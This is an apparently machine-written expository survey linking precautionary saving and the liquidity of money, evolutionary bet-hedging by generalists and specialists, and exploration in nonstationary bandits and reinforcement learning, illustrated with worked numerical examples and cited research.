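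For small risks, the best amount to save in this example is about a quarter of absolute prudence, −*u*‴/*u*″, times the variance of income. Halving the spread of incomes therefore cuts saving to about a quarter of its previous level.

Saving doesn't keep a choice open here, because the person makes only one decision and then spends whatever money there is, so an account locked until next year would serve them as well as cash.

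Impatience can hide this motive. If the person with logarithmic utility has a discount factor of 0.75, they would borrow 0.14 against a guaranteed income of 1. With the risky income, they neither borrow nor save. The risk has reduced their borrowing by 0.14, but a researcher looking for savings would find none.

*Buffer-Stock Saving and the Life Cycle/Permanent Income Hypothesis* (1997) describes people who are impatient to spend but also want savings in case their income falls. If their incomes are uncertain and they are impatient enough, their spending grows on average as fast as their earnings, regardless of their exact preferences. *The Nature of Precautionary Wealth* (1997) estimated how people's wealth varies with the uncertainty of their income. Wealth responded less to uncertainty about long-run income than it would if people were patient enough to start saving for retirement early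 in life. For most of their working lives, people seemed to hold wealth mainly to protect their spending from short-term swings in income.

Precautionary saving may have only a small effect on a whole economy. *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Risk and Aggregate Saving* (1994) modelled people who cannot insure against changes in their own earnings. With plausible values for risk aversion and for the variability and persistence of earnings, this risk raised total saving only modestly. When earnings were highly variable and persistent, it could add as much as 7 to 14 percentage points to the saving rate. These model results suggest that the size of the precautionary motive depends heavily on how long bad times last.

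### Holding money in order to wait

Keynes (1936), in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, listed several motives for holding cash. People need it to cover the gap between payday and their spending, and some hold it because they fear bond prices will fall. His "precautionary motive" combines saving for sudden expenses with keeping money ready for unforeseen chances to buy something on good terms. He also thought people keep a single pool of money for all these purposes and don't divide it up even in their own minds. The size of a bank balance is therefore weak evidence of why somebody holds it.

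The cost of holding cash is the interest it could have earned. Keynes calculated that if a long-term bond pays 4 percent, a rise of 0.16 percentage points in the interest rate over a year lowers the bond's price enough to cancel that year's interest. At 2 percent, a rise of 0.04 points is enough. So when interest rates are low, people give up little by holding cash and risk more by holding bonds.

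Leijonhufvud (1984), in *Hicks on Time and Money*, describes a 1933 paper in which the British economist John Hicks took up Frank Knight's point that people with perfect foresight would not want cash balances. By 1974 Hicks was writing that liquidity "is not a property of a single choice" but concerns a related sequence of choices, made by people who know they will learn more if they wait.

Suppose an investor who doesn't mind risk has 100. Three securities cost 100 each. One will be worth 130 at the end of the year and the others 100, but nobody yet knows which one. Each trade costs 3, and a security bought now pays an extra 2 by midyear. If the investor will learn nothing new by midyear, buying now brings 110 − 3 + 2 = 109 on average, and waiting until midyear to buy brings 107. If the investor will learn at midyear which security is the good one, and securities cannot be resold, buying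 now still brings 109 on average, but waiting brings 130 − 3 = 127, so the investor should hold cash until then even though it pays nothing.

Jones and Ostroy built an early model of the demand for money on this idea. In *Liquidity Preference and Knightian Uncertainty*, Nishimura and Ozaki (2014) describe money in that model as the asset with the lowest transaction costs, which people hold so they can wait for uncertainty to resolve before investing.

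Kapur (2010), in *Liquidity Preference and Information*, proves that the forest result also holds for a choice between cash and several irreversible investments, so more precise news never makes moving out of cash more attractive. He proves the same when the cash a person carries forward limits their later investment, provided that each extra unit of investment adds no more than the one before. In both cases, cash affects later payoffs only by limiting what its owner can do, unlike the savings in Epstein's example.

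The example also assumes that the good security still costs 100 at midyear. Keynes pointed out that if news affects everyone's judgment in the same way, prices adjust at once without any trading. The good security would then cost 130 as soon as the news was out, and the investor would have gained nothing by waiting. Cash is more useful to someone who learns something others don't know, or who wants to build a factory whose cost doesn't rise when its prospects improve.

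### Are trading costs enough?

If the investor can resell a security at midyear, also for a fee of 3, the advantage of holding cash falls from 18 to 2. Someone who buys now has a one-third chance of already owning the good security and otherwise pays 6 to switch, so buying now brings 130 − 3 + 2 − 4 = 125 on average, compared with 127 for cash. If trading were free, buying now would bring 132 and cash 130.

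It might seem that trading costs explain why people hold money. Salanié and Treich found that in their version of Jones and Ostroy's model, costs alone have no such effect. An investor starts with an amount *a* of a security, hears news about its return *x*, and moves to an amount *b*. The cost *c* depends on the size of the trade, *t* = *b* − *a*. The later payoff is

*bx* − *c*(*b* − *a*) = *ax* + *tx* − *c*(*t*).

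The best trade depends on the news but not on *a*, so the news is worth the same whatever the investor already holds.

Suppose the security is equally likely to gain or lose 2 against cash, and trading *t* units costs *t*². After good news everyone should buy one unit, and after bad news everyone should sell one. Either trade gains 2 − 1 = 1. Someone who owns nothing can still profit from bad news by selling short (selling borrowed units).

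In Jones and Ostroy's model, investors cannot sell short or hold more than one unit of any security. Salanié and Treich attribute the advantage of money to these limits. In the example, the limits stop people who own none of the security from acting on bad news, and people who own a full unit from acting on good news, so the news is worth only 0.5 to each. It is worth 0.75 to someone with half a unit, who can either buy or sell. The limits do make the starting position matter, but here they favour a mixture of cash and the security.

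Cash does better when there are many things to buy and the investor can afford only one. With three securities, an early buyer has a two-in-three chance of owning the wrong one. If trading were free, limits on holdings would not favour cash, because the investor could switch freely between permitted holdings.

### Cash when the odds are unclear

Nishimura and Ozaki extended the idea to a fund manager who receives money in every period, sees the return currently on offer and can irreversibly invest any amount up to the cash in hand. The manager should invest everything if the return is above a threshold and nothing if it is below. A wider spread of returns with the same average raises the threshold, so the manager holds more cash.

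Ambiguity, where the manager has no single probability distribution, lowers the threshold for investing. Suppose the manager can invest now and earn 10, or wait for an offer of either 0 or 30, and delay costs 2. At even odds, waiting is worth 13, so the manager should wait. If the manager knows only that the chance of the better offer is between 30 and 70 percent, and plans for the worst case of 30 percent, waiting is worth 7 and the manager should invest now.

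This result depends on what is ambiguous. The fund manager knows what today's investment will pay but is unsure about tomorrow's offers. Investors in a crisis may instead be unsure what their own investments will pay. The same caution could then lead them to hold cash, which would reconcile the result with the common view that people want more cash in a crisis.

### What a general-purpose resource can be turned into

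Money can serve many purposes only while other people accept it. Keynes observed that its usefulness comes entirely from its exchange value. In *Liquidity, Business Cycles, and Monetary Policy* (Kiyotaki and Moore, 2016), money circulates because it is more liquid than other assets, not because it has a special function.

Keynes divided the return on any asset into its yield, minus the cost of keeping it, plus a liquidity premium, which is what people would pay for the convenience and security of being able to dispose of it. A house mainly provides a yield, surplus wheat mainly costs money to store, and cash mainly provides liquidity. He therefore saw some merit in proposals to make people buy stamps periodically to keep their banknotes valid, since this would give money a storage cost too. In the example with three securities and resale, a charge of more than 2 percent on cash would make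 buying now the better choice.

Inflation has a similar effect, because the same cash buys less each year. If people lose confidence in a currency, another asset may take over its role. Keynes thought gold might keep that role in a country that had switched to paper money.

Technical change can also make a general-purpose resource useless. A blank videocassette could record any programme, but it was useful only to someone with a machine to play it.

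Other resources become less general-purpose when buyers disappear. In 1930 Keynes called one asset more liquid than another if it is "more certainly realisable at short notice without loss". Kapur explains that Hicks thought this definition combined too many properties to rank every pair of assets. One later measure was the average time an asset takes to sell if the owner follows the best selling plan. By that measure, a house can become more liquid when finding buyers gets more expensive, because the owner accepts a lower price sooner.

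A house is also hard to sell for a good price when many people have lost income, which is when its owner is most likely to need the money. *Liquidity Portfolios* models a related problem, in which larger shocks force people to sell assets on worse terms. Owning several such assets may help little if one recession affects them all. Keynes noted that people need less cash if they can rely on an overdraft, but banks may stop lending in a crisis.

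### When specialised assets are better

People who already know what they will need may do better to buy it now. Keynes gives an example in which 100 quarters of wheat (a quarter is an old measure of grain) cost £100 today and £107 for delivery in a year, while money earns 5 percent interest. A miller who keeps £100 will have £105 after a year, enough for about 98 quarters. A miller who is certain to need wheat does better to buy 100 quarters now, provided that spoilage and storage cost less than the value of about two quarters.

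A specialised asset can be better than cash even when the need for it is uncertain, if its price tends to rise when people need it. Suppose a household has 100 to spend on either fuel or other goods, which all cost 1 per unit today. Next winter is equally likely to be cold or mild. In a cold winter the household will want only fuel, which will cost 2, and in a mild one it will want only other goods, which will still cost 1. Cash will buy 50 units of fuel or 100 units of other goods, an average of 75 useful units. If the household buys fuel now, it will have 100 units in a cold winter and can resell them for 70 in a mild one, an average of 85. Fuel is the better choice if the chance of a cold winter is above 37.5 percent. If fuel still cost 1 in a cold winter, cash would buy 100 useful units in either winter and would be better unless a cold winter was certain.

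People can also hold both flexible and inflexible assets. *On Random Preferences, Future Flexibility and the Demand for Illiquid Assets* models investors who don't yet know what they will want and can choose among money and two other assets. These investors always hold some of the asset that pays most at maturity, even though it is the least flexible. A household that will burn at least 40 units of fuel in any winter can likewise buy those 40 units now and keep the rest of its savings in cash.

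## Generalists and specialists in fluctuating environments

A plant can divide its seeds between a type suited to wet years and a type suited to dry ones, much as a household can divide its savings between fuel and cash. Biologists measure success by fitness, which here means the average number of surviving offspring per individual. A specialist has high fitness in some conditions and low fitness in others, while a generalist does fairly well in all of them.

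Suppose an annual plant that specialises in wet weather has a fitness of 2 in wet years and 0.4 in dry ones, while a generalist has a fitness of 1 in both. Wet and dry years are equally common and come in random order. Over many years the specialist almost always dwindles, even though its average fitness, 1.2, is higher than the generalist's.

### Why growth follows the geometric mean

A population of 100 specialists grows to 200 in a wet year, then falls to 80 in a dry year. In either order, one wet year and one dry year multiply the population by 0.8, which is equivalent to multiplying it by √0.8, or about 0.89, every year. This is the geometric mean of the specialist's fitness, compared with 1 for the generalist.

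If a fraction *p* of years are wet, a type's long-run growth rate is

*p* × log *W*(wet) + (1 − *p*) × log *W*(dry),

where *W* is its fitness in each kind of year. This is the logarithm of the geometric mean. Donaldson-Matasci, Lachmann and Bergstrom (2008), in *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty*, justify it with the law of large numbers: almost every long sequence of years contains wet and dry ones in roughly their expected proportions, and in such a sequence the type with the highest geometric mean grows most. The specialist's growth rate is 0.693*p* − 0.916(1 − *p*), which is positive only if more than about 57 percent of years are wet.

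The arithmetic mean is still a correct average, but a specialist's descendants rarely multiply that fast. If wet and dry years are equally likely, one specialist has an expected 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million, descendants after 100 years. Nearly all of that expectation comes from histories with far more wet years than usual. The specialist beats the generalist only if at least 57 of the 100 years are wet, which has a probability of about 10 percent.

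A type that leaves no offspring in dry years has a geometric mean fitness of zero, however well it does in wet ones. A single dry year drives it to extinction, which is irreversible.

### Fitness sets and the grain of the environment

*The problem of mediocre generalists* traces this line of research to the ecologist Richard Levins, who asked in the 1960s why every species isn't a generalist if conditions vary everywhere. His best-known treatment of the question is the book *Evolution in Changing Environments* (Levins, 1968), but he had already set out the main argument in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966).

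Levins plotted each type of organism as a point, with fitness in one environment on the horizontal axis and fitness in the other on the vertical axis. The points for all possible types make up the fitness set. The wet-year specialist is at (2, 0.4). Suppose there is also a dry-year specialist at (0.4, 2). A population with equal numbers of both has an average fitness of 1.2 in either kind of year, which is the midpoint of the straight line between them. The generalist, at (1, 1), lies below that line, and Levins called such a fitness set concave. If the generalist had a fitness of 1.3 in both kinds of year, it would lie above the line and the set would be convex. Levins expected convex sets when the environments differ little compared with what one individual can tolerate, and concave sets when they differ more.

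The best population also depends on the grain of the environment. In a fine-grained environment, each individual meets both conditions many times in its life, so its fitness is the ordinary average, *pW*₁ + (1 − *p*)*W*₂. In a coarse-grained environment, each individual lives in only one condition, and if the condition changes between generations, growth follows the product *W*₁ᵖ*W*₂¹⁻ᵖ. If the plant's weather changed from week to week instead of from year to year, the wet specialist would have a fitness of 1.2 every year and would replace the generalist. To avoid declining, it would need wet weather only 37.5 percent of the time, instead of 57 percent.

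On a convex set, the best population consists of a single intermediate type. On a concave set, fine-grained change favours specialists in the more common condition, and coarse-grained change over time can favour a mixture. Levins reached similar conclusions with a second model with a continuous range of environments and a third that included simple genetics. He took this agreement as a sign that the result didn't depend on any one model's simplifications.

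Grain can be a confusing term, because conditions vary in space as well as time. Levins admitted that his 1962 paper had not separated spatial grain from temporal grain. Seeds that scatter across wet and dry patches each experience only one condition, but their lineage gets the ordinary average every year. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues therefore prefer to ask whether a change affects individuals separately or the whole population at once. The distinction matters because, as with the trader's two roads, having several chances helps less when they all fail together.

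### Four responses to change

A fixed generalist has the same body in all conditions. It needs no information, and in the example its numbers never change.

A plastic organism senses the conditions and adjusts to them. If a plant could take the wet form in wet years and the dry form in dry ones, its fitness would be 2 every year, minus whatever it lost by sensing and adjusting. *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against* simulated organisms that met ten conditions in a lifetime and could adjust instantly without losing any fitness. In fewer than 3,000 generations they evolved to match every condition almost perfectly. Real organisms lose some fitness by maintaining their sensors and may respond too late.

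A mixture of specialists can last through bet-hedging, in which one genotype produces offspring of several types with no cue about which will be needed. If the wet and dry specialists were separate genotypes, a run of wet years would leave the population with few dry specialists. A single genotype that produces both types of seed restores the balance in every generation, and in the example it grows by 20 percent a year whatever the weather.

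Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues describe a simple model of seed dormancy that Dan Cohen published in 1966. A seed that germinates survives only if the year is good, so a plant whose seeds all germinate will lose them all in the first bad year. The best fraction to germinate equals the probability of a good year. When types can survive in more than one condition, the best mixture is more uneven. In the wet and dry example, the share of wet-type seeds should be 1.5*p* − 0.25, where *p* is the probability of a wet year. If 60 percent of years are wet, 65 percent of the seeds should be the wet type, and if more than about 83 percent are wet, all the seeds should be. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues show that this straight-line relationship holds for any shape of trade-off, but only over a limited range of environments.

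One example is a frog that lays eggs in ponds that may dry up. Tadpoles that take longer to mature become larger, fitter frogs but are more likely to die before they can leave the pond. Depending on how common dry years are, a frog may do best if all its tadpoles mature at the same age, between 32 and 34 days, or if some mature at 34 days and others at 48, with none in between.

*Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* defines bet-hedging more strictly, as a strategy that raises the geometric mean of fitness while lowering the arithmetic mean. With 60 percent wet years, the pure wet specialist has an arithmetic mean of 1.36 and a geometric mean of 1.05, while the best mixture of seeds has means of about 1.25 and 1.22. A fixed generalist can also be a bet-hedger by this definition, and is then called a "conservative" one.

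In the fourth response, a lineage of specialists adapts after each change, as new mutations replace the old type. It is badly adapted for a while after every change. With the fitnesses in the example, it outgrows the generalist if it has the right form more than 57 percent of the time. If conditions change every 20 generations, it therefore has about eight generations to catch up. Baronchelli, Chater and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution in a Changing Environment*, modelled specialists that followed a moving target and generalists that the changes didn't affect. Specialists could dominate if some feature of the environment was stable enough.

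The ability to adapt quickly can itself evolve. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* found that lineages can evolve genotypes that produce useful mutants more often. This happened most readily when the environment switched between two familiar states about every 30 generations.

### Sensing or switching at random

Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler compared plastic organisms with bet-hedgers in a 2005 model of a growing population, such as a colony of bacteria. The environment switches at random between several conditions, each suiting a different type of cell. The plastic organisms have a sensor that makes every cell switch towards the right type, but the sensor slows their growth all the time. The bet-hedgers have no sensor, and their cells change type at random, at rates that don't depend on the current condition.

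Random switching has two costs. Some cells always turn into the wrong type, and after each change the population must wait while the few cells that were already suited to the new condition multiply. Faster switching increases the first cost and reduces the second. Kussell and Leibler found that the best rate of switching from type *j* to type *i* is

*b*ᵢⱼ / τⱼ,

where τⱼ is the average time that condition *j* lasts and *b*ᵢⱼ is the probability that condition *i* comes next. If a condition lasts 100 hours on average and is followed by heat 70 percent of the time and by cold otherwise, each hour 0.7 percent of the cells should switch to the heat type and 0.3 percent to the cold type.

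To compare this with sensing, suppose every condition lasts τ on average, the right type grows faster than the others by Δ, and cells with a sensor switch to the right type at rate *H*. Sensing is better if its cost in growth, *c*, satisfies

*c* < (1/τ) × [1 + log(Δτ/2) − log(1 + Δ/*H*) + *I*].

The last term, *I*, is the entropy of the environment, which measures how hard it is to predict the next condition. The table gives the highest cost at which a sensor is worthwhile, as a percentage of Δ, when Δ and *H* are both 1 per hour.

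| Average length of each condition | Next condition always the same | Four equally likely next conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 19% | 33% |
| 100 hours | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 hours | 0.65% | 0.79% |

A sensor is more valuable when changes are unpredictable and less valuable when the environment stays stable for long periods, because the organism continuously uses resources to maintain the sensor but benefits from it only around a change. Random switching is therefore better than sensing when change is rare and sensing requires a lot of resources.

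*Phenotypic diversity and population growth in fluctuating environment* (2009) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that sensing works best when change is slow. But in this model sensing does not reduce growth, and the organism has to use the present condition to prepare its offspring for the next one. Suppose the plant can adjust its seeds to this year's weather. If next year's weather is unrelated, the sensor is useless, and the best the plant can do is the half-and-half mixture, which grows by a factor of 1.2. If the weather stays the same 70 percent of the time, 80 percent of the seeds should match this year's weather, and the factor rises to 1.3. At 90 percent, all the seeds should match, and the factor is 1.7. Slow change makes today's conditions a better guide to tomorrow's, but the organism also needs that guide less often. Which effect matters more depends on how much the sensor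 reduces growth.

*Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* gives a general measure of a cue's value in models of seed dormancy. A cue raises the growth rate by its mutual information with the environment, which is how much the cue reduces uncertainty about the coming year. If each type survives only in its own kind of year and both kinds are equally common, a perfect cue doubles the yearly growth factor, but a cue that is right 80 percent of the time raises it by only 21 percent.

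Kussell and Leibler's rule for the best switching rate assumes that each condition lasts long enough for the population to settle into a stable mix. *Phenotypic switching of populations of cells in a stochastic environment* (2017) found that when the environment changes at an intermediate speed, cells should switch slightly faster than it does. An experiment described in *Bacterial growth* (2018) provides some support for the general idea. Researchers used a chemical to control how fast cells switched, and in a rapidly changing environment, the fast switchers grew faster on average than the slow ones.

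Bacteria also hedge in this way. About one in a million cells in a fast-growing population of *E. coli* is a "persister", which doesn't grow but can survive antibiotics, according to *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals*. The same review describes an experiment in which another bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, evolved to switch randomly between forms when researchers kept changing which form had the advantage.

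### What evolves in the laboratory

All these comparisons assume that generalists give something up. Biologists can test this by letting populations evolve in constant and fluctuating conditions and then measuring how well they grow in each.

*Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach adaptive outcomes* (Fasanello, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the largest such experiments, which followed 448 lineages of brewer's yeast for 50 days, or about 500 generations. Some lineages lived with a constant level of salt or copper, at 0, 40 or 80 percent of the dose that would kill their ancestors. For others the level alternated daily. The researchers plotted the average gains of the lineages from the constant 0 and 80 percent treatments and drew a line between them. A generalist had sacrificed some gains for its breadth only if it fell below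 the line.

In salt, 58 of 105 lineages from fluctuating treatments fell significantly below the line, 30 were not detectably different from it, and 17 were above it. In copper, 46 of 88 fell below the line, 34 were not detectably different from it, and 8 were above it. Most generalists were therefore at a disadvantage, but a substantial minority had none that the experiment could detect, and a few did better than the specialists' results would suggest was possible.

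The disadvantage of evolving in a fluctuating environment may not be permanent. Yeast that evolved in constant copper showed no clear loss of fitness in copper-free medium, yet the lineages in fluctuating copper still fell behind. Fasanello and colleagues suggest that these lineages may have been adapting more slowly. If so, 500 generations is too short to show whether they would have caught up. The disadvantage could also last, because trade-offs may appear only once a population has used up the mutations that help in every environment.

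In *The emergence of performance trade-offs during local adaptation*, Bono, Smith and colleagues (2017) reviewed earlier experiments and found that trade-offs were more likely to evolve in uniform environments than in varied ones. Selection can't remove a weakness that appears only in conditions the population never encounters. A specialist may therefore perform poorly elsewhere because its ancestors never lived there, and not because adapting to its own environment required it.

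Even long specialisation doesn't always produce a trade-off. *Correlated responses to selection across diverse environments during experimental evolution* describes populations of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled pond organism, that spent 4,000 generations at a constant 24 or 37 °C. All grew faster than their ancestors at both temperatures. At 24 °C, the populations that evolved at 37 °C improved by 191 percent, slightly more than the 187 percent gain of those that evolved at 24 °C. In *Adaptation to pH stress by Vibrio fischeri can affect its symbiosis*, bacteria spent 2,000 generations in acid, in alkali or alternating between them, and both specialists and generalists became fitter than their ancestors in the conditions they had faced.

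Fluctuation doesn't guarantee a generalist either. In *A sink host allows a specialist herbivore to persist*, researchers alternated plant-eating mites between wheat and a grass called brome. The mites never adapted to brome and died out, though more slowly than on brome alone. *Competition constrains parasite adaptation to thermal heterogeneity* found that changing temperatures produced generalists when a virus that infects bacteria evolved alone, but that competition with a second virus limited this adaptation.

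These results suggest that the disadvantage of being flexible varies a great deal between organisms and may shrink over time. When a generalist has no such disadvantage, the case for it is as simple as Kreps's case for having an extra option with no drawback.

### Selection without a planner

The trader, the forest planner and the firm compare possible futures before choosing, whereas today's plant lineages survived because their traits happened to suit past conditions. These lineages will do well in future only if conditions keep changing in much the same way.

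The geometric mean is also the wrong measure for the choices most individuals face. A risk-neutral trader offered a single gamble with the specialist's payoffs should take it, because an average of 1.2 is better than a certain 1. The geometric mean matters to someone who reinvests everything year after year and cares about how things will usually turn out. A trader making only one journey also gains nothing by choosing a road at random, since that can't be better on average than taking the best road. Bet-hedging works for a lineage because its members do different things in the same year, although the seeds that stay dormant in a good year or sprout in a bad one lose by it.

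Natural selection doesn't reliably maximise long-run growth even for lineages. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* describes a model in which the type with the higher geometric mean fitness can be less likely than the other to take over a population of around 100, if the types differ only slightly.

In large populations, where many helpful mutations compete at once, specialists can also win by getting a head start. A specialist mutation that arises at the start of a favourable period multiplies quickly, so its descendants acquire further helpful mutations sooner and keep their lead after the environment changes. McEnany and Good (2026) modelled this process in *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments*. In some of their simulations, a mutation that helped much more in one environment than in the other was 10 to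 100 times as likely to spread to the whole population as a generalist mutation with the same geometric mean. A specialist can even beat a generalist with a higher geometric mean, which may slow the population's adaptation in the long run.

In the same model, successful lineages tend to pick up mutations suited to the next environment shortly before it arrives. The mutations arise at random, and the timing looks like foresight only because the lineages that acquired them at the wrong time have disappeared.

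## Learning and exploring while the environment changes

Unlike a plant lineage, an agent that learns can experiment on purpose. But experiments use up time or money, and their results may soon be out of date. The simplest model of this is the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs. Suppose testing an unfamiliar action uses up 1 unit of payoff and has an even chance of revealing a gain of 0.1 per round over the agent's usual choice. The expected gain is 0.05 per round while the result holds, so the test is worthwhile only if the gain lasts more than 20 rounds on average. If the gain disappears at a constant hazard rate, that rate must be below 5 percent per round.

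An agent whose environment changes every ten rounds should therefore stick to its usual choice, even though a better action is often available.

### Forgetting old observations

An agent that averages everything it has ever observed will be slow to notice a change. One remedy is a sliding window, which averages only the latest *W* observations. Another is a discounted estimate, which keeps every observation but multiplies its weight by a fixed factor for each round that passes. (This factor applies to old evidence and has nothing to do with the discount factor for future rewards.)

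Faster forgetting makes an estimate more current but also noisier. Suppose an action's payoffs vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean rises by 0.01 per round. With a window of 10, the agent's estimate is typically off by 0.32, nearly all of it due to noise. With a window of 100, it is off by 0.51, nearly all of it because the observations are old. The best window is 27, which gives a typical error of 0.24, and a discounted estimate with a factor of 0.93 does equally well. If the mean rises an eighth as fast, the best window is about four times as long and the error is half as large. In general, the smallest achievable error is roughly proportional to the cube root of the speed of change.

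The agent must also decide when to retry actions it hasn't used lately. A common method is to choose the action with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the action's estimated payoff plus a margin for uncertainty. As old data on an unused action drop out of the window of recent observations, the margin grows, and eventually the agent tries the action again.

Researchers measure such methods by their regret, the reward they lose compared with always choosing the best action in each round. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, proved that with upper confidence bounds, worst-case regret grows at the slowest possible rate whether the agent uses a sliding window, discounts old observations or erases its memory at regular intervals. At least in the worst case, the speed at which an agent forgets therefore matters more than which of these methods it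 uses.

### How much change a learner can tolerate

In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) set a limit, called the variation budget *V*, on how much payoffs can change. The amount of the budget used is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change in any action's mean payoff from one round to the next. Payoffs can change gradually or in a few shocks. In one of the paper's illustrations, a budget of 3 is used over the whole period in one case and within the first third in the other.

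With *A* actions and *T* rounds, the lowest worst-case regret that any method can achieve grows as

*A*^(1/3) × *V*^(1/3) × *T*^(2/3),

ignoring constants and logarithms. The cube roots have the same origin as those in the window example. The average change per round is *V*/*T*, so the typical error is proportional to (*V*/*T*)^(1/3), and *T* rounds of such errors add up to *V*^(1/3) × *T*^(2/3).

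If the environment gradually settles down, so that *V* stays fixed while *T* grows, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If the environment keeps changing at the same rate, *V* and the regret both grow in proportion to *T*, and the agent keeps losing the same amount per round however long it has been learning.

A variation budget is a rough measure of difficulty because it includes changes that don't affect the agent's choice. If all payoffs rise by 3 together, the change counts as 3 toward the budget, but the best action stays the same. In Min and Russo's simulations, variation shared by all actions hardly affected performance.

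An agent also needs to know which information will last. Thompson sampling, a popular method, draws a set of payoffs at random from the agent's beliefs and picks the action that is best in that draw. Suppose one action always pays 0.5 and another pays 0 or 0.9 with equal probability, independently each round. The second action averages only 0.45, and the agent can't use its payoff in one round to predict the next. But if the agent treats the current payoff as something to learn, it will draw 0.9 half the time and pick the second action, losing an average of 0.025 per round indefinitely compared with always picking the first.

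To avoid this, Yueyang Liu, Benjamin Van Roy and Kuang Xu proposed predictive sampling, in which the agent gives up immediate reward only for information that will still be useful later. The agent instead simulates a sequence of future payoffs, works out what they would imply about the next payoff, and picks the action that then looks best. Here the future tosses imply nothing about the next toss, so the agent values the second action at 0.45 and always picks the first. If the coin were tossed only once, the future payoffs would reveal the result, and the agent would explore.

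### Options that change while nobody uses them

In the models so far, an action's payoff may change, but the agent's choices don't affect how it changes. In a restless bandit, each option is a small MDP with two transition functions, one for when the agent uses it and one for when it doesn't. For example, if two technicians look after ten machines, the machines they work on tend to improve and the others tend to wear out. Leaving an option for later therefore affects the condition it will be in.

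Finding the best policy for a restless bandit is extremely hard (PSPACE-hard), even for an agent that knows both transition functions. Peter Whittle suggested giving each option an index, which is the charge for using it that would make the agent indifferent between using it and leaving it alone. The agent uses the options with the highest indices. If a machine earns 5 today with a technician and 2 without one, and its condition tomorrow will be the same either way, its index is 3. If the technician also prevents wear, the index is higher.

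*Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (Shisher, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) extends this to transition functions that are unknown and drift. The agent estimates them from a sliding window of recent episodes and widens its margin of error by the amount they could have drifted over that window. If a total drift of 2 is spread evenly over 1,000 episodes, a window of 50 adds 0.1 to the margin. The regret again grows as *V*^(1/3) × *T*^(2/3), where *T* is now the number of episodes. However, the paper measures regret against the solution to a simplified problem, because the true optimum is too hard to compute. The simplified problem replaces the limit on how many options the agent can use at once with a penalty for each use.

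Knowing which transitions are impossible also helps an agent learn. In one wireless example, a base station chooses which users to hear from, and the state is the age of its latest information about each user. Each age can only increase by one or reset to one, so the base station doesn't have to learn the probabilities of any other change.

### Why a connected world can look disconnected

In an MDP, an agent can learn about a distant state only by going there. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, studied an agent that doesn't know the rewards or the transition function, both of which may drift within a variation budget. They measured its performance by dynamic regret,

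Σ (ρ*ₜ − E[*r*ₜ]),

where *r*ₜ is the agent's reward at step *t*, and ρ*ₜ is the highest average reward that any policy could earn in the long run if the dynamics of step *t* lasted for ever.

This comparator always uses the best policy for the current dynamics and never prepares for the next change, so an agent with foresight could do better. Cheung and colleagues proved that, for fixed budgets, this agent's advantage grows no faster than √*T*, so its average advantage per step approaches zero as *T* grows. Their proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps on average. The diameter, *D*, is the largest of these averages when the agent always takes the quickest route.

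A standard method for fixed environments keeps the set of transition functions and rewards that are plausible given the data, and acts as if the most favourable of them were true. Cheung and colleagues constructed a two-state example in which the obvious adaptation to drift, using only the last *W* steps of data, fails.

The states are like two rooms, each with doors A and B. At any time, one door leads to the other room and the other leads back into the same room. The agent can always cross in a single step, so the diameter is 1. In both rooms, B leads to the other room at first, and the doors swap roles every 100 steps.

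| Steps | Door that crosses | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | B | Tries A in room 1 and stays there |
| 101–200 | A | Tries A once and crosses, then tries B in room 2 and stays there |
| 201–300 | B | Tries A in room 2 and stays there |
| 301–400 | A | Tries A once and crosses back, then tries B in room 1 and stays there |

The agent has tried A in each room 101 times and crossed once, and has tried B in each room 99 times without crossing. It estimates that the journey takes about 101 steps. Its observations are accurate, but averaging them produces a model of an environment that never existed. With longer windows and longer gaps between swaps, the estimated journey keeps getting longer, and the usual allowance for statistical error is too small to correct this. The agent may ignore a large reward in the other room because it believes it has lost an option that was available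 all along.

The remedy is to make the agent more optimistic. Cheung and colleagues widened the set of plausible transition functions by an amount η, measured by adding up the sizes of the changes in all the probabilities. If η is 0.1, the agent can assume that 5 percentage points of probability move from staying to crossing. Even without the allowance for statistical error, this raises the plausible chance of crossing through door A from about 1 to 6 percent and shortens the journey the agent expects from 101 steps to about 17.

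Too much optimism makes the agent follow plans that don't work, so η has to be small. The proof that a suitable value exists has two cases. If the true current transition function lies within the widened set, the agent's model includes journeys no longer than the true ones, which limits its regret. If the true function lies outside the set, the environment must have changed substantially within the window. Each such change uses up part of the variation budget, so this can't happen often.

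With the best window and widening, the regret is at most of order

*D* × (*B* + 1)^(1/4) × *S*^(2/3) × *A*^(1/2) × *T*^(3/4),

where *B* is the combined budget for rewards and transitions, *S* is the number of states, *A* is the average number of actions per state and *D* is the largest diameter at any time. Running the agent for 16 times as long on the same budget multiplies this bound by 8, compared with about 6.3 for bandits. An agent that doesn't know the budget can achieve the same bound by dividing its time into blocks and treating the choice of window and widening as a bandit problem of its own.

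The longer version of the paper, *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2019), gives a condition under which the agent needs no extra optimism: for every pair of states, there is a single action that always has at least a fixed chance of leading from the first to the second. The two rooms don't meet this condition because each door stops leading to the other room for a while. A shop managing its stock can meet it, under a mild assumption about customer demand.

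### When to start again

Other methods restart the learning process. Wei and Luo (2021) developed one that needs no advance knowledge of how much the environment will change. It takes a learning algorithm that works well in a nearly fixed environment and restarts it after detecting too much change.

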